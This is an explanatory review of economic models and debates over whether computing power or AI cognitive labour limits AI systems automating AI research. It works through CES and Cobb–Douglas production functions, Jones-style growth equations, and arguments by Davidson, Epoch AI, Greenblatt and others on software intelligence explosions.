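# Is software or compute the binding constraint on AI automating AI research?

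## What AI research consumes and what it means for one input to be the limit

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing new artificial intelligence models. AI companies increasingly give parts of this work to their own AI systems, which is called AI R&D automation. More capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI, so progress could feed on itself. The strength of this feedback depends on what research needs besides thought. It also needs computing power (compute), data and time, and running more AI systems as researchers does not give a company more chips.

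According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Institute uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, with no human intervention, and considers it uncertain how far and how fast companies will get there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes much the same division of work in research at the company, with high-level planning making up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produced between January and August.

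Agents perform unevenly on the research tasks they are given. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They were good at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

### One idea, from proposal to release

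Suppose a researcher at a large developer suspects that a different rule for adjusting a model's weights, the internal numbers that change during training, would let the model learn as much with less computing. Having that idea and picking it over a dozen others both take cognitive labour, which is the thinking, coding and deciding that research needs, whether people or AI systems do it. Picking well depends on what researchers call research taste, the skill of knowing which experiments to run and how to read their results.

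Someone then writes the code, along with the tests that will show whether the new rule works. If an AI agent writes them, the developer also uses research inference compute, the computing power that runs AI systems while they work as researchers or engineers. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of it a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In November Udinmwen put the daily bill of the heaviest users at up to $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* takes its title from a trend fitted to the company's recent usage.

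The team then runs small trials, training one small model with the old rule and another with the new rule on the same data, and compares the two. These trials use experimental compute, the computing power that goes into trials and into models the developer does not release. Small trials can finish in hours, so the team can try many variants and discard most of them.

A good result on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. Some gains shrink as models grow. Others are scale-dependent improvements, changes whose benefit increases with the amount of compute used in training, and a small trial may miss them. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison at several sizes. If each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, the largest of three uses about 90 per cent of the total. These experiments also require cognitive labour, because someone has to recognise that an odd result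 comes from a bug, or decide that a marginal gain does not justify the next larger run.

If the gain holds, the developer includes the new rule with other successful changes in the final training run, which uses training compute, a very large amount of data and a lot of calendar time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Fine-tuning and other improvements to a trained model take much less time. Extra researchers, human or artificial, do little to shorten a run that has started. After the run, the developer tests the model, decides whether to release it, and can use it in the next round of research. OpenAI says that all the steps in this process have to go right together, so that a failure at any of them can delay the rest.

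### Three uses for the same chips

Developers use compute to run experiments, to run AI researchers and to train the final model. All three uses count as R&D compute, which is the compute used to build models rather than serve customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the three separately because a shortage of each affects a different part of AI progress. Developers use experimental compute and research inference compute, which runs the AI researchers, to find better algorithms, and then use training compute to turn those algorithms into capable models.

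AI researchers and their experiments run largely on the same chips, so a chip running an AI researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time. An episode at OpenAI gives some idea of how easily chips can be reassigned. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, one of its classes of model, to more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra's allocation of chips for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, fell by 59 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, enough to offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures suggest that a developer seldom leaves chips idle for long when it can no longer use them for one purpose, but they cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't show how readily the same chips could switch to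 running agents.

Framing the question as "software or compute" is slightly misleading, because AI labour runs on compute and better software lets the same chips do more. Algorithmic efficiency measures this second effect for training. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. As a simple gauge, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks and the fact that some gains depend on scale.

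Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its training compute while its algorithms become four times as efficient has twelve times as much effective compute. Software progress is broader than algorithmic efficiency because it includes any gain in capability that does not come from more computing power, such as a gain from better data. Many studies measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

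### Loose and strict limits

The term "binding constraint" can loosely mean the input whose increase would raise research output most, or strictly mean the input that must increase before more of anything else helps. Forecasts need to distinguish these two senses, though people at AI companies tend to call whatever they are waiting for a bottleneck.

Suppose a team can design twenty trials a week but has enough chips to run only ten. If all twenty are equally promising, adding a second team of designers achieves nothing, and chips are the limit in the strict sense. But some trials are usually more promising than others. With more thought, the team might pick a better ten or find a way to get the same answer from a smaller run. Chips are then the limit only in a loose sense, because more thought still improves what the team can learn with the same chips, though adding chips might help more.

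Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows from a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If, for illustration, research output had an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to compute and 0.3 with respect to cognitive labour, doubling compute would raise output by about 52 per cent and doubling labour would raise it by about 23 per cent. Compute would then be the binding constraint in the loose sense, but a hundredfold increase in labour, of the kind automation might bring, would still roughly quadruple output.

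That sum assumes constant elasticities, but they would very likely change. As more labour is added to a fixed stock of chips, each addition may contribute less than the last, until a loose limit becomes a strict one. How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Much of the economic argument about AI research depends on this number.

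### Now, after automation, and for how long

People arguing about bottlenecks often conflate three questions: what limits research now, what would limit it if AI did all the cognitive labour, and whether the limit would slow progress or halt it.

Even evidence about the present, which is the easiest to collect, is hard to interpret. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Agents relieving a shortage of labour could explain this, but so could more chips, equally well, because the company's stock of compute had also grown a great deal since 2025. Human attention still seems scarce there, since over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Any estimate of research uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies research output, also has to specify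 whose output is being measured. One researcher may get twice as much done while the developer as a whole gains far less because it is short of chips or waiting on a training run.

None of this settles what would happen under full automation, because the amounts of each input would be so different. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A laboratory that is short of researchers today could run short of chips as soon as it automates their work. Likewise, if researchers have to wait for chips today, that shows they could use more chips, but not that a vastly larger research staff would be useless.

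Cunningham and colleagues warn against the related mistake of treating full automation as enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. It may not be enough, because ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may lack some input that AI cannot supply. In their model, with outside inputs held fixed, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency can rise, hold steady or fall as efficiency improves. Only the rising case counts as self-sustaining acceleration. In the falling case, efficiency still improves, but by a smaller proportion each year. The regime can also change, so a real acceleration might last for a while and then fade. In practice, the supply of chips is not fixed, and a developer that runs short of compute orders more. The compute limit then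 ties the pace of research to the pace of global chip production.

### How the disagreement arose

The original argument had a single input, intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He did not discuss chips, experiments or diminishing returns in that passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

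Economists later added the missing inputs. In 2017, Philippe Aghion and colleagues worked out the conditions under which AI automation could accelerate economic growth. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a compute-centric model of AI progress, one of the first formal treatments of the subject. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper in the same line of work, Davidson's model covers all the inputs to AI progress, including hardware research and rising spending on compute, and allows for partial automation, in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. Forethought has since distinguished three loops: AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI with robots that build more chips. The software loop is the fastest, because retraining a model takes months while building a chip factory takes years. If it could keep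 accelerating progress on its own, with a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 work for Forethought that such an explosion is plausible. Their case starts from the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement yields enough extra AI labour to make the next round faster. Past efficiency gains in several areas of AI suggest returns in that range, though with wide margins of error. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate at about 50 per cent, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Their case is also stronger because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data they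 need to automate them. The argument requires that extra thought can replace much of the extra experimentation, through better choices of what to test, smaller trials and fewer wasted runs.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that researcher effort is probably not the only input to AI research. They accept that if it were, a software-only acceleration would be about as likely as not, which is close to Forethought's figure. But research also needs data from experiments, and among fields of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at around three to four times a year. If researcher effort and experiments can replace each other no more easily than labour and capital do in US manufacturing, the acceleration would die out before efficiency had risen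 tenfold. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low in quality and do not rule out a sustained acceleration. The matching growth rates are weak support, since a boom in investment could raise both.

Cunningham and colleagues list other possible limits on capabilities, including a shortage of training compute, for which they cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), and a lack of high-quality data. Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI, shares Erdil's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, although Eth and Davidson drew heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Erdil and Besiroglu still have high expectations of AI in general, and in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* they foresee an economy that doubles every year or two.

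## Economic models of how researchers and computing power combine

Forecasts of what automated AI research could achieve usually rely on a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of each input. Economists developed the common production functions for factories and whole economies, where the inputs are labour and machinery. In models of AI research, the inputs are cognitive labour and experimental compute, and the output is the pace of software progress. How much a huge automated workforce could speed up research on today's chips depends largely on one exponent in this function, which nobody has measured well.

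### A formula with a ceiling

The function most used in this debate is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, because it assumes that one input can replace the other equally easily at every mix of the two. Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour. If we measure all three as multiples of their present values, each equals 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is then the elasticity of output with respect to compute at today's mix, and 1 − α is the elasticity with respect to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is between 0 and 1.

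Suppose that α is 0.5, compute stays at 1, and automation multiplies labour by ten. With ρ = −0.4, labour's term is 10 to the power −0.4, or about 0.40. Averaging that with compute's 1 gives 0.70, and raising 0.70 to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives 2.4, so progress is about 2.4 times as fast. As labour grows further, its term shrinks towards zero while compute's half of the sum stays at 0.5, so output approaches a ceiling of 0.5 to the power −2.5, or about 5.7.

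As labour grows and output nears its ceiling, the limit tightens gradually from loose to nearly strict. At the start, a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.5 per cent. After labour has grown tenfold, the same percentage increase raises output by 0.28 per cent, and after it has grown a hundredfold, by 0.14 per cent.

With α at 0.5 and compute fixed, the pace of progress as a multiple of today's comes out as follows:

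| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

The choice of ρ makes fairly little difference for a tenfold increase in labour, but it largely determines the result for the very large increases that full automation might bring. The weight α also matters, though it has been debated less. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is about 16 if compute's weight is one third and only 2.8 if it is two thirds.

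### Cobb–Douglas, where nothing runs out

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Its elasticities stay constant whatever the ratio of compute to labour. If labour's exponent is 0.55 and compute's is 0.45, then with compute fixed, each tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 3.5. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 12.6, and there is no ceiling.

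Forecasters often choose the Cobb–Douglas form for its simplicity. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation group METR, uses it to combine labour and compute. The model's bottleneck is within labour rather than between labour and compute. AI automates a share f of research tasks, people do the rest, and neither can substitute for the other. Even if AI did its tasks instantly, labour would speed up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), or ten when AI does 90 per cent of the tasks. The note's author spent about 15 hours on the model and expected to revise some of its assumptions.

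The October model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats research tasks as complements, with σ between 0 and 1, and leaves the role of experimental compute to later work. "Complementarity" can therefore mean quite different things in different models. The spread of automation would ease a shortage of human judgement on the tasks AI cannot do, but not a shortage of chips for experiments.

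Even without a ceiling, a purely software-driven acceleration can fail to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated compute's elasticity at about two thirds, reasoning that in a competitive market it should match compute's share of research spending. That leaves one third for labour. If only labour grows while compute stays fixed, the return to research falls to a third of its measured value. This puts all of their estimates of that return below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, even under the assumption most favourable to labour in the table above.

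### From factories to laboratories

The manufacturing estimate that Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI applied to AI research comes from Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014). It is built from data on individual American plants, and accounts both for plants changing their mix of workers and machines when relative costs change and for production shifting between plants with different mixes. Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity for the whole sector at about 0.7 and found it had been stable since 1970. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives the ceiling of 5.7.

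Erdil and Barnett did not show how this value implies that an acceleration would fizzle out within a tenfold gain in efficiency, but one way to reconstruct the calculation is to use the return to research. Suppose AI labour grows in step with algorithmic efficiency while experimental compute stays fixed. Progress then speeds up only while the return to research, multiplied by labour's current elasticity, is greater than 1. After a tenfold gain that elasticity has dropped to 0.28, so the return would have to exceed 3.5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values the acceleration would not begin, because labour's elasticity starts at 0.5 and the return would have to exceed 2. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim, provided that factories are a fair guide to AI research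 and that better algorithms do not allow more experiments on the same compute.

Later work on factories makes the analogy look slightly less favourable to the optimists. In the version of their study published in *Econometrica*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate a sector-wide elasticity of substitution of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since the 1970s. At 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double output. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, found values of only 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants, which would cap the gain from unlimited labour at 35 to 100 per cent.

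Because σ is lower for a single plant than for a whole sector, the relevant value depends on which of them an AI developer resembles. A team with a settled way of working is rather like a plant. A whole company can also shift effort from research that needs many chips to research that needs few, much as production moves between plants, so its σ would be higher. The manufacturing data don't show how much higher.

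Erdil and Barnett's second, looser piece of evidence is that scientific progress had not sharply accelerated even though software libraries and, more recently, AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming that research requires. They took this as a sign that research tasks are complements, but noted that it does not bear directly on the balance between thought and experiments. The evidence is weaker now than when they gave it, because it predates AI writing most of the code at leading developers.

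### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note that calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Several of his replies question whether economic estimates should be used at all. Davidson had heard of estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15. In the studies that produce such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. Estimates also tend to show less substitution over short periods than over long ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms with a glut of labour need time to invent methods that use it well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise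 their work in days or weeks, whereas human industries took years.

Factory data also measure the number of workers but not how smart or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the point about quality stands because choosing better experiments can save chips, while an extra worker on an assembly line offers no comparable saving.

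Other replies concern what research needs. Teams need experimental results, and compute is only a means of getting them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so faster software progress would increase both inputs together. Smaller, better-designed experiments would also get more results from the same chips. Some ways of improving AI, such as improving the software around a finished model, need few large experiments. Davidson describes CES as a weakest-link formula, but research may need only one route that works.

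The reply about more efficient experiments has a serious weakness. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms make experiments and final training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If a useful experiment must be at least some fraction of the final run's size, measured in effective compute, the developer can run no more useful experiments than before. It is uncertain whether such a minimum exists. Small trials can mislead, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs.

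Davidson then infers ρ from his own judgement of the maximum speed-up. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited cognitive labour could do, he considers a maximum below 10-fold implausible, which rules out a ρ below about −0.3. He also doubts that the maximum is below 30-fold, so he settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. Someone who thinks progress could go at most five times faster could use the same method to arrive at Epoch's figure, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could take that position.

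Davidson says that within his preferred range, the choice of ρ matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That seems to understate its effect, since at a thousand times today's labour the table gives a tenfold speed-up for a ρ of −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up for a ρ of 0. He defines a software intelligence explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, and his overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that one happens despite compute bottlenecks. He was unsure whether this meant he disagreed with Epoch.

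### The choice of starting point

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that both sides had implicitly assumed the calculation is reliable when it starts from present conditions. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Using the CES formula with ρ set to −0.4, Bob could conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster. This conclusion is absurd, since real companies already move vastly faster than Bob could. Greenblatt asked why the same calculation should be any more reliable when people make it today.

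Working through the example gives a partial answer. Suppose, for illustration, that today's workforce is 4,000, so that Bob supplies one 40,000th of today's labour. If the inputs are evenly balanced today and ρ is −0.4, Bob's progress is about 7,300 times slower than ours, and unlimited help would speed it up about 41,000 times. The formula is therefore consistent with Bob being desperately short of colleagues. He wrongly set α at 0.5 in a world where labour's elasticity is 0.99. Davidson replied along these lines, arguing that the inputs are roughly balanced today, since companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute.

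Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by three or four. If the two inputs are balanced now and ρ is −0.4, the model implies that compute's elasticity was about 0.98 at the start of that period, so extra researchers would have been almost useless then. If the inputs were instead balanced at the start, extra chips should be almost useless now. Both implications conflict with how the industry has behaved, since companies were keen to hire researchers at the start of the period and are keen to buy chips today.

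Chips became far cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If compute and researchers were strong complements, compute's share of the budget should have fallen as a result, but compute has not become a minor expense. Strong complementarity is therefore hard to reconcile with the present balance, even if companies adjust their spending until both inputs are worth buying. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model and took it as further reason to put ρ above −0.2.

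### A slower company with the same chips

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* develops Greenblatt's point by comparing three imaginary companies. Each has a total of 10 million H100-years of computing (the H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia), but they differ in how much thinking goes with it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
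| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | As at leading companies after rapid hiring | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp's disadvantage in research labour relative to NormalCorp is roughly as large as AutomatedCorp's advantage. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's year of progress in about a tenth of a year or less. He argues that if losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor, and his best guess is a speed-up of around 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster has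 to explain what is special about the present level of human ability. Chan and colleagues make a shorter version of the argument, observing that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

The CES formula itself, though, can explain why SlowCorp would lose far more speed than AutomatedCorp would gain. Leaving quality aside, Greenblatt's figures for speed and headcount, with his allowance for duplicated work, change labour by a factor of roughly 150 in each direction. Under an evenly weighted Cobb–Douglas function, SlowCorp would be 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 12 times faster, which is close to Greenblatt's guesses. With ρ at −0.4 and the inputs balanced at NormalCorp, SlowCorp would be 36 times slower and AutomatedCorp only four times faster. Someone who believes in strong bottlenecks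 should therefore expect SlowCorp to do terribly, and that expectation doesn't imply a high ceiling on the speed-up from adding labour.

Greenblatt anticipates this with the example of a wheat farmer, who would lose the crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. He doubts that AI research is at such a balance point, partly because compute has grown so much historically and partly because companies cannot simply pay for people who think faster. He also imagines aliens who stand in the same relation to us as SlowCorp does to NormalCorp, and who make the same argument about their own position. He says that unless we know we are not the aliens, we should expect both steps to be similar in size.

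Unlike the aliens, however, we know that researchers are asking for more chips, which they would not do if labour were very scarce relative to chips. Davidson makes this point but gives it limited weight, because he suspects that even the aliens could use extra compute for large automated searches over possible designs.

A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* raised a different difficulty. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and current research methods are not designed for that ratio. A SlowCorp placed in today's world would struggle, but one that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its searches and learnt to finish training runs in a day. The reader thought the second company was the fair comparison, but had no idea how fast it would progress. This objection seems right, and it makes the intuition much less persuasive.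 It also suggests that AutomatedCorp, which has 50 years to adapt its methods, might suffer less from the change in ratio than SlowCorp does.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

Davidson's own attempt to defend the bottleneck view replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials large enough to be informative about the next big model. If such a trial takes one per cent of the compute of the largest training run, a developer can run 100 × (total compute ÷ compute of the largest run) of them. That number has probably not grown over the past decade, because the largest runs have expanded at least as fast as total compute. Greenblatt's historical argument is then much weaker, since neither input has grown much faster than the other. This change also explains why companies spend so heavily on chips, which they need to keep the number of useful experiments from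 falling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from developers' spending under both definitions of the compute input and obtained opposite answers.

The argument then depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Davidson asks whether anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, which may have been too weak to show any benefit. Greenblatt replies that if only experiments near the scale of the largest models counted, nearly all past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to future models, yet developers still use the transformer, the network design behind most language models since 2017. He adds that AI researchers could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to its size. He estimates that using a thousandth of the training compute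 would set them back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research were going many times faster. Davidson agrees that the strategy is plausible.

### Letting ideas accumulate

CES describes a single period. It takes the labour and compute available now and gives the pace of progress now, whereas an intelligence explosion is a process in which today's discoveries alter tomorrow's inputs. One proposal for modelling automated research on constant compute therefore begins with Charles Jones's work on economic growth, in which the flow of new ideas depends on the ideas already found. In one notation, with A for the stock of ideas,

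dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × K^κ × L^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which ideas accumulate. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and κ and λ measure how strongly discovery responds to compute and to labour. To represent automated AI research, the proposal multiplies compute by A^γ, because better algorithms get more from each chip, and labour by A^δ, because they also make AI researchers more effective. If the physical stock of chips and the number of AI researchers stay constant, only A varies, and progress accelerates when κγ + λδ is greater than β, meaning that the two benefits of better ideas together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them.

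Its author prefers this form because it includes the feedback that the dispute is about. Even if extra labour could do little with a fixed stock of chips this month, improved algorithms might make both the labour and the chips more productive next month. This is a real improvement on arguments that derive a ceiling from the CES formula without considering that feedback. However, multiplying a power of compute by a power of labour is the Cobb–Douglas assumption again, so the equation rules out a hard ceiling before any evidence is considered. It also adds δ, the effect of better ideas on AI researchers' effectiveness, for which the author knows of no measurement or historical parallel.

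The two approaches are compatible, as the author notes, because a CES function can replace K^κ × L^λ in the growth equation. The disagreement is then about which inputs better algorithms multiply. If they multiply useful experiments and cognitive labour by the same factor, the CES function grows by that factor too, whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling rises with the inputs. If they multiply only labour, because useful experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest model, the ceiling doesn't change and ρ determines how soon research reaches it. Davidson's optimism about compute depends on the first case being nearer the truth, while Epoch's argument requires something like the second.

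### What would pin down ρ

Cunningham and colleagues don't choose a functional form because they think the right one depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from human researchers, which are both poorly understood. They say that judging whether progress is accelerating at a given moment requires only the local elasticity, which is how much progress responds to a small improvement in AI. A developer might be able to measure that without knowing the full functional form, but forecasting how far an acceleration would go requires the full form.

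They suggest that developers could survey research managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would help a good deal in estimating α but very little in estimating ρ. With even weights, doubling labour raises output by 33 per cent if ρ is −1, by 38 per cent if it is −0.4 and by 41 per cent under Cobb–Douglas. No manager's guess is precise enough to distinguish between these cases, although they differ widely in how far output can grow when labour increases and compute stays fixed. The limit is 2 times current output if ρ is −1 and 5.7 times if it is −0.4, while Cobb–Douglas has no limit.

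Larger changes in the mix of labour and compute would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, with AI labour as a cheaper stand-in for people, and Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets. How scarce each input is depends only on the ratio between them, so taking chips away is as useful as adding researchers, and much cheaper. A team with a hundredth of its usual compute would produce about a tenth of its usual output under an evenly weighted Cobb–Douglas function, and about a twenty-sixth if ρ were −0.4. A short trial would still tend to exaggerate the bottleneck, because the team would have little time to learn to work with fewer chips.

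## Models of AI improving AI when computing power is fixed

Models of how automated research would develop over many rounds usually hold the number of chips constant and start from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The Jones model is the growth equation from the previous section without its compute term. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by taking A as algorithmic efficiency and L as research labour:

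dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β again measures diminishing returns, or how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). With a research staff of constant size, growth slows if β is positive, stays steady if β is zero, and accelerates if β is negative. Economists have found β well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required an ever larger research effort.

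AI could supply that growing effort itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, algorithms become twice as efficient and the same chips can run two such researchers. What follows depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
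|---|---|---|
| Fizzling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. Progress still accelerates in the last one, because each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before while the workforce doubles. All its doublings together take only eight months, after which the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency, though in practice some physical limit would slow progress first. Software can also improve quickly when each doubling takes longer than the last. If automation cut the first doubling to one month and each later one took 35 per cent longer, software would still improve about 30-fold in a year, which Eth and Davidson estimate is roughly equal to today's progress from software and hardware together.

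In the Jones model, efficiency grows at a constant rate when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so the return to research is λ/β. The threshold of 1 for this return assumes that AI labour grows at the same rate as efficiency.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI labour does not necessarily grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so Cunningham and colleagues model the relationship in two steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is n, and the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is m.

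Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Capability then rises by n per cent and research effort by mn per cent, which raises the flow of new ideas by λmn per cent. The larger stock of ideas changes the flow by a further 1 − β per cent. Growth speeds up only if the flow rises by more than the 1 per cent by which the stock has grown, so 1 − β + λmn must be greater than 1. Rearranging gives

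(λ/β) × m × n > 1

In words, the return to research, multiplied by research effort's elasticity to AI capability and by capability's elasticity to algorithmic efficiency, must exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research and n from existing data. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the stock of chips had all been roughly tripling each year. For n, they define capability as the exponential of the ECI score. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points, an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in training compute, which would fail if many improvements depend on scale.

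The condition becomes 1 × m × 6.5 > 1, so m must exceed about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must add more than about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured m directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift in their own work. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the whole product about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

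Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour's elasticity were 0.5, four times the labour would only double research effort, and the product would fall to 0.28. The return to research is also uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of efficiency growth from 2024 and a guess at how developers divide their research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is below 1 unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

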